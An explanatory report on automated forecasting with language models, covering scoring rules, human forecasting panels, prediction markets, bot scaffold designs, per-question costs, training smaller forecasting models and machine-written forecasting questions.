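# Language-Model Forecasting for Cheap, Real-Time Probability Estimates Beyond Human Capacity

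## Probability forecasts and the limits of human capacity

Automated forecasters are programs that estimate how likely future events are. Current ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A user types in a question about the future, and the program searches the news, reasons about what it finds and returns a probability without human help. People have produced probabilities for much longer, in panels of proven forecasters, on public forecasting websites and on prediction markets, where traders bet on events. But good human forecasters are scarce and slow, and most questions that someone might want to ask never reach one. Interest in automated forecasters comes largely from that shortage.

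### Questions and their rules

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, once asked whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake (a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person). Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public the same question for *ForecastBench*, an ongoing test that compares language models with people.

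The headline is open to interpretation, so the rules define what counts as a yes. By 31 December 2024, a politician must claim to have lost an election because of a deepfake of them, and more than three million votes must have been cast in that election, which is the threshold for "major". The claim alone is enough, without proof that the deepfake changed the result. In July 2024, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 29%.

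A question's resolution is the decision about its answer once the outcome is known, and forecasters say that the question "resolves" yes or no. Sometimes the platform annuls a question instead, for example because the data source named in the rules stops publishing or because something happens that the rules do not cover. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate at Metaculus, where people write the questions with some care, at about 8%.

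### Scoring forecasts in bulk

A single resolution is poor evidence about a forecast. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend. Its pro forecasters, who have proven records and are paid by the platform to set a benchmark, gave it 78%. The bots gave it 20%, and Musk did not go. In *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, Metaculus lists this among the bots' biggest wins and says the pros relied too heavily on his attendance in 2023 and 2024. That may be right, but a forecaster who says 78% expects to be wrong more than one time in five, so the miss could have followed either a sound estimate or a foolish one. Bosse and colleagues make the general point that the ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we observe only one outcome.

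The remedy is to score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference between forecast and outcome, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Five invented forecasts show the arithmetic:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
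| 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| **Average** | | **0.102** |

Most of the penalty comes from putting 60% on something that did not happen. Someone who answered 50% to all five questions would score 0.25 on each, whatever the outcome, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster with no information. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts, score 0.081 on ForecastBench after adjusting for question difficulty, about two thirds of the way from 0.25 to a perfect 0.

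The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

It still takes many questions for the better forecaster to reliably get the better score. Suppose that 100 independent events each have a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. The forecaster who says 60% gets the better Brier score whenever fewer than 65 of the events happen, which occurs about 12% of the time. With 400 events, that chance falls to about 1%. Real question sets need even more questions because their outcomes are correlated. Twenty questions about the same war provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones.

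Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about 20% happen. It is easy to mistake this for accuracy. In the set of 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues tested, 29% resolved yes. Someone who somehow knew that figure and answered 29% every time would have perfect calibration, and would be no help at all in telling a likely event from an unlikely one. Bosse and colleagues separate the two qualities by sorting forecasts into ten bins, from low to high, and splitting the score:

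Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of that bin's events that happened. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's share and the overall share, so it grows when events with high forecasts and events with low forecasts happen at different rates. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, which the forecaster can't affect. The person who always says 29% scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, so a score of 0.25 is too easy to beat on a question set where most answers are no.

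### Panels

The first superforecasters came out of a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. The tournament ran for four years and drew over a million forecasts on 500 questions, according to *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is about 2,000 forecasts per question. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led one of the teams, and Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment, a company that now sells forecasts. According to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, its network has nearly 200 professionals, its staff help clients word their questions, and clients get answers "within days".

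For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in 2024, gave each 20 questions from a set of 200, and guaranteed each $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. Every question got at least three answers, and eight on average. The guaranteed fees came to $39,000, or $195 a question, not counting the bonuses or the organisers' time. The researchers left the more laborious questions, about combinations of two events, out of the human set because "expert human forecasters are expensive".

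Researchers have not often collected predictions from superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It used statistical extrapolation to compare new models with the old panel.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. That looks roughly right for a single commission, though Good Judgment takes days. The $195 figure is a bulk price, for people who answered a whole batch of questions under one set of instructions. Either way, a panel is too slow and expensive for checking a claim in the morning paper.

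More money would not help much in the short run either. At the ForecastBench pace, all of Good Judgment's professionals together could answer about a thousand questions once each in nine days, with no time to update earlier answers. Karger and colleagues gave language models 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions in each round. They chose that number so that nobody could answer all the questions by hand in that time.

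### Open platforms

Open platforms avoid the fees by taking forecasts from volunteers. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the community prediction. By its own count, the site has gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions in 12 years, or around 145 predictions per question and five new questions a day. Good Judgment's open site has more than 100,000 users. But volunteers choose which questions to answer, and someone has to write each question and its rules. A firm that wants to know whether one of its suppliers will miss a delivery in March is unlikely to find enough volunteers to forecast it.

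### Prediction markets

Prediction markets motivate forecasters with money rather than goodwill. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 29 cents implies a 29% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% can buy at 29 cents and expect to gain 11 cents per contract, and the buying pushes the price up. Traders correct the price only if they find the expected gain worth the effort.

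Most of the money traded on prediction markets goes to a small share of them. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* puts monthly trading on the two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, at nearly $24 billion in April 2026. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) examined 802,863 Polymarket markets that resolved between January 2023 and May 2026. The median market had a lifetime trading volume of $3,542, while the mean was $84,404. The top 1% of markets accounted for 62.4% of volume and the top 10% for 88.6%, while nearly a third never reached $1,000. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds similar concentration when related markets are grouped into events, with the largest 1% of events accounting for 64.0% of volume.

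Those sums buy very little research. A trader who spends $1,000 on contracts at 50 cents, when the right price is 55, can expect to make $100, and that one trade would be more than a quarter of the median market's total trading volume. Prices can still be accurate when trading is thin. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found smaller forecast errors in markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and suggest that niche contracts attract informed specialists.

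The choice of subjects is probably the tighter limit. Qin and Yang counted about a million ordinary yes-or-no markets on Polymarket between November 2022 and April 2026:

| Category | Markets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 483,663 | 47.8% |
| Price movements | 301,304 | 29.8% |
| Crypto | 160,926 | 15.9% |
| Politics | 21,700 | 2.1% |
| Finance | 18,443 | 1.8% |
| Other | 17,284 | 1.7% |
| Science and technology | 3,969 | 0.4% |
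| Culture | 3,806 | 0.4% |

Many of these markets are nearly identical. In Mahrous's data, 343,098 of them, more than two in five, were on whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down within a 15-minute window. Only 135,896 had wording that no other market shared when numbers and dates were ignored. Trading on Kalshi is also concentrated, with 43.2 million trades on sport. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), politics had the highest median number of trades per market of any Kalshi subject, at 127.

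In 2024, Karger and colleagues gathered 2,060 actively traded or forecast questions from four platforms. Polymarket supplied 915 of them. About half of those were on sport and three were on health or biology, compared with 71 on health or biology from Metaculus.

Alexander also complains that traders exploit resolution rules that do not match the plain meaning of a question. Formal challenges are rare. Mahrous found them in 0.31% of markets with usable records, though those markets carried 5.8% of all trading volume. The rate was 0.08% for markets that settle from an automatic price feed and 1.01% for markets with no identifiable source, where someone has to interpret what happened. Challenges do not capture the whole problem, since a trader who loses on a technicality may just give up. Still, the complaint seems to apply to a small minority of markets.

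### Machines as helpers

IARPA had already tried to extend human forecasting effort with machines in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) covers two systems built for the competition, SAGE and MATRICS, which both showed people a machine's forecast and then combined human and machine forecasts. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), 1,085 people used SAGE on 398 forecasting problems over eight months. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled users who saw the machine's forecasts did better than skilled users who saw only historical data.

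The developers concluded that such a system might need fewer people to cover more questions. That is plausible, but roughly a thousand participants covered only 398 problems in eight months, or about 50 a month. Conventional statistical models also need a series of past values to extrapolate from, and many important questions have none. Karger and colleagues give the example of the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. A language model can at least attempt an estimate without such a series.

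### Why equal accuracy might be enough

By July 2026, several automated forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. That month, Alexander asked in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) what would follow if they never improved. Bots that only match top human forecasters might seem to add nothing, since the world already has those forecasters.

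Alexander thinks language-model forecasts add a great deal because human forecasts take so much work to get and use. The client has to find a superforecaster, explain at length what the question means, wait, and then persuade colleagues that the answer deserves attention, so only a few institutions bother, and only for a few very important questions. Someone who reads about a charity that hopes to end the common cold will not pay a panel to assess it, but might well pay a few dollars for a program's estimate while still reading. Bastani and colleagues had earlier made the milder claim that models could change decision-making by widening access to good forecasts.

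Human capacity also limits trading on forecasts. A skilled person may spend hours finding a mispriced contract and hours more estimating its value, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A program that forecasts equally well can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

Alexander admits that short supply may not be the only thing limiting the influence of forecasts. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and one more expert, even a tireless one, might not stop them.

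The argument also depends on automated forecasters staying accurate on new kinds of questions. They matched human forecasters on questions from forecasting platforms and public data series, which people had already thought worth asking or which a template could produce. Much of the benefit that Alexander describes lies in questions that nobody else would take up, where there is no human forecast for comparison. In November he said the open problem was how much less successful the machines would be on less traditional questions, such as what would happen to crime rates if a city cut its police budget.

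## How an automated forecaster works and what each forecast costs

An automated forecaster consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that runs the model's searches, has it answer the question several times and combines the answers. The model is usually one that anyone can pay to use, from a company such as OpenAI or Google. Most of the design choices are in the scaffold, and they largely determine how much each forecast costs.

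Alexander tried FutureSearch's commercial forecaster in July 2026 and described the run on Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The forecaster started three subagents (additional model runs that each researched part of the question) and had read 16 websites after two minutes. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, and Alexander paid $8 for the run.

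### Reading the question

The first step is to decide what counts as a yes. Halving the rate of colds could mean half as many colds or half as many people who catch one in a given year. The human superforecaster whom Alexander asked for a second opinion gave 5–10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording is interpreted.

For each Metaculus question, the scaffold pastes the question and its rules into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own bots in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Those bots take part in FutureEval, the site's tournaments for automated forecasters, with the same instructions but different models, so the models can be compared. The prompt begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job". It then gives the question, some background, the resolution rules with their fine print, a summary of the news and today's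 date.

The prompt also states that nothing has yet satisfied the rules. This line and the date help because a model's training data ends months before the question opens, and models easily mistake the current date. Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 prize-winning bot builders for *Programming Prescience* (2026). One builder's bot placed a date such as 25 May in an earlier year, and so treated the event as past. Another bot forecast with near certainty that Google's share price would rise above a threshold because the price had been above it before.

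### Searching

The simplest scaffold searches once, before the model sees the question, and gives the model a summary of the results. Most of Metaculus's own bots work this way, using AskNews, a news-search service. More elaborate forecasters search in rounds, and the model uses the results of each round to choose the next search.

One of the highest-placed bot builders interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues described a question about how many "Freedom Cities" a website would list. The bot loaded the site, took an image of its map and counted 29 dots. It then found that the page dated from 2022, looked up its author on LinkedIn and saw that he had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped. An update looked unlikely, so the bot gave 29 a 90% probability. A single news search would probably have found none of this.

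Searching in rounds also seems to make repeated attempts agree more. In a test by a researcher named Berman, cited by Metaculus, it cut the share of questions with large disagreements between attempts from 21% to 6%. The choice of search company matters less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and the differences in their performance could have been due to chance. But the AIA Forecaster, a system of several cooperating agents, did far worse when its developers switched search off.

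Splitting a question into conditions helps to direct the search, because each condition can be searched separately. FutureSearch's answer on colds reads as a chain of four conditions. The science has to work against more than 200 viruses. The products have to reach the market in time, though the project's own plan puts that five to seven or more years away. Enough people then have to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. Finally, somebody has to measure the fall in colds, although the US keeps no routine count of them. If each condition had even odds given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

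Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results from Amharic PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

Some web pages that are easy for a person to read are hard for a program. De Neufville mentions sites that depend on JavaScript, and builders complained to Dhawka and colleagues about interactive dashboards that show a figure only after someone sets the right filters. One builder wanted the current price of plywood to forecast its future price, but Home Depot makes automated access difficult, so he built his own database of useful series. Building a database is reasonable for a few dozen recurring subjects but impractical for 10,000 unrelated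 questions, so an automated forecaster will do best where the evidence is in open text.

### Base rates and scenarios

A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. For the cold question, FutureSearch cited 50 years of failed vaccine efforts and the Covid lockdowns, when infections with rhinovirus, the most common cause of colds, dropped only modestly and then rebounded. One builder quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* (2026) gives the model a base rate for the type of question before giving it any news, and limits how far the model can move from that rate. The builder considered this the bot's most valuable feature.

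Other builders have started from human forecasts. One told Dhawka and colleagues that his bot takes the crowd's probability as its prior and adjusts it for news, by an amount that depends on how solid the prior looks. Metaculus has since stopped showing bots its community prediction, partly so that tournaments would resemble situations with no existing consensus. Bots can still use prediction markets, but the markets' rules rarely match the question exactly, and neither markets nor crowd forecasts help with a question that no one else has asked.

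Metaculus's prompt then has the model write four things before it answers: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to no, and a scenario that leads to yes. For colds, the time left is 14 years, and if nothing changes, people will go on catching them. A "no" scenario might be that the sprays work in trials but hardly anyone uses them every day. A "yes" scenario would need something like a cheap product that works against most of the viruses. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That weighting suited the spring 2026 tournament, in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. The model ends its response with the probability.

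More elaborate instructions have not done much better. In two rounds of prompt experiments, Metaculus found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did significantly worse than others. It also found little or no gain from having the model answer as several different personalities. Both findings come from few prompts or few questions.

### Combining several answers

The same model gives different probabilities for the same question on different runs, so Metaculus's bots run their prompt five times and submit a combined figure. If five runs on the cold question gave 3%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median would be 7%, but the one high answer would pull the mean up to 11%. Some builders instead average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability, which would give 8%.

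Repetition helps only as far as the runs make different mistakes. Say that each forecast misses the ideal probability by an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Builders mix models from different companies because averaging forecasts reduces error more when the errors are less correlated. To illustrate with hypothetical correlations, if five runs of one model have errors correlated at 0.8, averaging them leaves 84% of a single run's error variance, and averaging a thousand runs would still leave about 80%. Averaging five models whose errors are correlated at 0.5 leaves 60%. nostreambot, written by Jan Flatley-Feldman, takes the median of several leading models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors correlate less with those of the others.

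However, adding forecasters regardless of their quality does not work. After the spring 2026 season, Metaculus pooled its best bots into teams of different sizes and compared the teams with its pro forecasters. Teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, but results got worse beyond ten as weaker bots joined. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to identify the best size.

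A median ignores the reasons behind each answer, so some scaffolds give the answers to a supervising model, which looks for the source of a disagreement and resolves it. One builder's bot searches the web again at this stage for the fact that would decide between two conflicting forecasts. Another builder, in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, averages three or four cheap models and calls a stronger "adjudicator" only when they disagree. This avoids paying for the stronger model on easy questions, but it would miss errors that all the cheap models share.

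GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, uses most of these steps. According to its builder, it runs research in parallel through AskNews, two models from the search company Perplexity, and GPT-5 with web search. Separate assistants take screenshots of the pages linked in the resolution rules and read the images. The bot then makes several forecasts, checks them against the platform's requirements and combines them. Metaculus relays this description but doesn't attribute the win to any part of it. None of the top ten bots that season was open source, and Metaculus reports scores but not designs for most of them, including Cassi in sixth place.

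Added complexity often doesn't improve forecasts enough to justify its cost. One builder whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed combined 54 predictions per question. Six bots each forecast a low, a middle and a high scenario, then refined each scenario into three variants. Another builder weighted eight predictions by the model's stated confidence. Both systems were among the less competitive in the sample. A top-five builder said that nearly every time he tried something fancy, the result was worse than leaving the model alone. Another did decently with one model and no combining. These are recollections from prize winners, few of whom had tested their changes on many questions, but they are consistent with the rest of the evidence, which shows uneven gains from complexity.

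### What the surveys of bot makers found

After each season, Metaculus asks bot makers how they built their bots and compares the answers with the scores. After the autumn 2025 season, 39 developers responded, including 29 prize winners. Winners reported a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question and the bottom half about $0.50.

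The survey for spring 2026 suggests this is not a recipe. In *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, Metaculus correlated 33 features with the scores of up to 42 bots. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | r = 0.42; winners averaged 1.75, others 1.00 | r = 0.19 |
| Model calls per question | 28 for winners, 7 for others | r = 0.20 |
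| Cost per question | $1.40 for the top 15, $0.50 for the bottom half | r = 0.17 |
| Explicit base rates | r = 0.38 among winners | r = 0.02 |
| Limits on extreme forecasts | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did it | r = −0.19 |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners | r = 0.34 |

Four of the 33 spring correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but none remained statistically significant after Metaculus adjusted for the number of tests. One or two would have passed by chance even if no feature had made any difference.

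Both surveys also overrepresent prize winners, who had to answer to collect their money. Winners made up 62% of the spring respondents in the analysis, compared with 28% of all participating owners. Builders with more money probably also do more of everything, including paying for better models, and the surveys cannot separate these effects. Heavier research and more calls may help a little. Looking up similar questions is the only strategy with clear support in both seasons, and it works only if someone has already asked something similar.

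### What a scaffold is worth

In autumn 2025, Metaculus tried to measure the effect of the whole scaffold by comparing bots with a plain version of the same model. It used the peer score, which compares the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the typical probability its competitors gave, on a logarithmic scale. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance scores about 8 points higher than one who gave it 60%.

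The five best scaffolded bots beat their plain versions by 5 to 11 points per question. Newer models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth about six to twelve months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus put it at about nine months.

Metaculus picked those five bots because they had done well, so some of their lead was presumably luck. But several people in the field told Alexander in July that the nine-month figure understated what scaffolds could do by then. Spring 2026 was also the first season in which none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten.

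Some of the gain may be available without any scaffold. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard version and a high-reasoning version, which writes out more intermediate work before it answers. The high-reasoning version scored better for all eight models, by nearly 7 points for GPT-5.1 and about 2 for GPT-5.2. The extra reasoning also costs money, since companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes.

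### Prices and running times

Published cost figures are scarce. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers. Eight of those papers were on agents, and none of the eight reported the cost of running the models.

One exception is *Foresight Arena* by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast rounds of about seven Polymarket questions. They estimate what a round costs in payments to the model's provider, with web search switched on:

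| Model | Cost per round | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $0.10–$0.30 | 1.4–4.3 cents |
| GPT-5 | $0.10–$0.25 | 1.4–3.6 cents |
| Grok 4 | $0.05–$0.15 | 0.7–2.1 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.02–$0.05 | 0.3–0.7 cents |

These estimates are for models released in 2025 and were made before the benchmark had any live results. The agent can also look up the current market price and the past week's prices, which give it most of an answer but aren't available for most questions. A few cents is therefore probably too low for a question that no market covers, because the forecaster has to do the research from scratch.

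Builders who compete for prizes spend more. One told Dhawka and colleagues that a typical question cost about $1, and another estimated €3. The $8 that Alexander paid as a customer presumably includes the company's margin. Much of the difference in cost comes from how much text the models read and write. One of the best builders said his bot produces 10 megabytes of logs for each prediction. Another tried mixing models and having a review bot weigh the forecasts, which doubled or tripled his usage with little improvement.

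Even the most expensive of these costs much less than a human panel. The superforecasters in the 2024 ForecastBench exercise cost at least $195 per question, about 24 times FutureSearch's price and 140 times what the top 15 bot makers spent.

Time is not much of a constraint either. FutureSearch took five minutes per question. Metaculus closes each tournament question after an hour and a half, and one builder's bot turns off some of its components as it nears its time limit. Finishing 10,000 questions within a day takes about 35 simultaneous runs at five minutes per question, or about 210 at half an hour.

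### The bill for 10,000 questions

A service that forecast 10,000 questions every day for a year would make 3.65 million forecasts. Most would be wasted, because the evidence on most questions does not change from one day to the next. Updating each question weekly would take 520,000 forecasts.

A third option is to update a forecast only when relevant news appears. Suppose that a simple program checks each question against the day's news, at one cent per question, and triggers a full forecast for the 5% of questions where the news matters. That would require 182,500 full forecasts a year, and the checks would cost another $36,500. Both the one cent and the 5% are assumptions.

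| Price per forecast | Daily | Weekly | After relevant news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $182,500 | $26,000 | $46,000 |
| $0.50 | $1.8 million | $260,000 | $128,000 |
| $1.40 | $5.1 million | $728,000 | $292,000 |
| $8 | $29 million | $4.2 million | $1.5 million |

When a forecast costs $1.40, updating weekly instead of daily saves 86%, and updating only when there is relevant news saves 94%. At 5 cents per forecast, the daily check for news costs more than it saves compared with weekly updates. Asking a human panel all 10,000 questions once, at $195 each, would cost almost $2 million, if enough superforecasters existed to answer them.

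Forecasts also become outdated when there is no news. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next 100 days, with the same chance each day until it happens, and it hasn't happened after 50 days, the chance that it happens in the remaining 50 is 1 − 0.8^0.5, or about 11%. A formula can make that correction for free. Detecting relevant news is harder because it may appear in a source that a cheap check does not cover.

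Foresight Arena's agent already works similarly. A cheap routine scans for new rounds, and the expensive forecasting step runs only in the last ten minutes before the deadline, when the information is freshest.

These costs exclude writing the questions, resolving them and checking that the forecaster works. Checking could be a serious problem at this scale. nostreambot's builder reports that his bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units, and about 150 by missing ten questions. Another builder told Dhawka and colleagues about a bug that corrupted the prompt while the models kept returning plausible but worse answers. Every test on 100 questions costs $100 at $1 a question, so most builders test little and read logs when an answer looks odd. One builder spots odd answers by comparing them with the community prediction, which he couldn't do for questions that no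 crowd has forecast.

### Training smaller models

An operator can also cut costs by replacing the rented model with a smaller one that it runs itself, after extra training on forecasting. In the basic method, the model is given questions whose outcomes are known and writes several answers to each. A program scores the answers by how close their probabilities came to the outcome, and training makes the better answers more likely.

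Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If a model is asked whether a fair die will land on six, the right answer is 17%. But if the die lands on two, an answer of 0% scores better, and that training step pushes the model the wrong way. These errors cancel only over many questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), an Oxford thesis, Levy imitated this with school arithmetic problems whose answers were numbers from 25 to 75. He treated each correct answer as a percentage chance and showed the model only the result of a random draw with that chance. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as one that saw the correct answers. In another run, with different random draws, it did little better than a model that received no reward for correct answers.

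Levy therefore trained on market prices. He took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, gave a small model a few paragraphs of news about each, and rewarded it for coming close to the price. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but its forecasts came closer to market prices than those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This shows that a small model can learn to imitate a market. It is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts events, or how it would do on questions unlike the most heavily traded ones.

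Other groups have trained on outcomes, and Metaculus summarises how close they came to the best models available:

- **Foresight-32B**, from the company Lightning Rod, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without the special training, scored 0.211. Foresight-32B also reached first place in the sports section of a live benchmark, Prophet Arena.
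- **OpenForecaster**, from Max Planck researchers, came near to an earlier generation of commercial models.
- **Mantic's model** is a version of OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b. Training raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better on this scale), level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic had tried it only in experiments.

According to Metaculus, neither Foresight-32B nor OpenForecaster matched the best commercial models of its time. Some of the evidence comes from private tests on settled questions, so it is unclear how well these models would forecast a broad set of open questions. Xu and colleagues say that training on outcomes alone can teach a model to give the base rate as a safe answer.

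Smaller models do not remove the whole cost, because a search costs the same whichever model reads the results. The trained models may be most useful alongside the expensive ones. The best combination in Mantic's experiments included its own model as well as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because the Mantic model's errors differed from those of the others.

### Where a statistical model does better

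Some questions do not need a language model. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from public data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and nearly a third of the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament had numerical answers, such as the average US petrol price in April. A conventional statistical model can forecast many of these from past values at almost no cost.

Xu and colleagues found no language-model system that had beaten the specialised models on the main weather or epidemic targets in the studies they reviewed. The specialised weather models include GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora, which are neural networks trained on weather data. The epidemic ones include the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined the forecasts of many modelling teams every week. In weather, language models mostly help after the forecast is made, such as by interpreting a warning and deciding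 who should act on it.

Evidence on whether language models improve forecasts of numerical series in general is mixed. One study that Xu and colleagues discuss removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. A later, larger study found that language models did help, and attributed the earlier result to that study's small scale. The two studies used different protocols, so neither is conclusive.

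Language models have a clearer advantage when the important information is in text and has not yet affected the numbers, for example after a policy announcement or an outbreak report. EventCast, which predicts online sales, uses a language model to summarise coming promotions and holidays for a numerical model. A service covering thousands of questions could divide the work similarly, sending a question about next month's rainfall to a weather model and using searches and repeated language-model calls only for questions with no data series to extrapolate.

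## Writing and settling questions by machine

Even with cheap forecasts, covering thousands of subjects requires someone to write the questions and later find the answers, and people do both jobs slowly. When Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully with AI help, each question took 13 minutes on average. At that speed, resolving 10,000 questions would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

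Bosse and colleagues work at FutureSearch, the company whose forecaster Alexander tried. The 100 questions came from an audit of a system, published in January 2026, that uses language models to write and resolve questions.

### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The system starts from seeds, texts that suggest a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of long-range revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. They had found that models without seeds repeat themselves and drift away from current events.

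For each seed, an agent (a language model that searches the web in rounds) proposed up to seven draft questions. A model that relies on memory instead of searching writes questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as whether a space mission will launch by the end of 2025 when the agency has already moved it to 2026. The agent wrote 14,073 drafts from the 2,500 seeds.

Another agent rewrote each draft question to include definitions, a time window and a source for the answer. Under its instructions, a question about whether Putin and Zelensky will meet had to define a meeting. A question could rely on newspapers to report the death of the Dalai Lama, but not on a consulting firm to publish a one-off estimate of AI investment before the deadline. The agent could also move a numerical threshold to where the outcome was most uncertain.

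Separate agents then checked each question:

- **Quality:** whether more research should lead to a better forecast. A question about a coin toss fails.
- **Ambiguity:** whether the terms have clear definitions and ten people reading the source would broadly agree on the answer.
- **Resolvability:** whether the source exists, and whether an agent could open it and settle the question with more than 95% confidence.

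Bosse and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating on all three. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to catch trivial questions, but so few forecasts fell below 2% or above 98% that they kept those questions. Software then grouped questions with similar wording, and a model removed the true duplicates. That left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

The system made about 49 agent runs for every question it kept, including drafting, rewriting and checking. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* defends this waste by arguing that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. The company also says that writing these questions costs far less than forecasting them at expert level.

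The filters were less strict than the ratings suggest. Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters judge 149 of the generated questions. The forecasters accepted 75% and rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

It may be impossible to catch every bad question from its wording. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He then wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and his co-authors think most disputes come from later developments, such as conflicting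 reports, which can't be foreseen by checking the wording.

### Finding the answers

Most of the questions in the FutureSearch study had deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the system resolved them in January. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer independently. They disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, settled those. In total, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and 5 were annulled.

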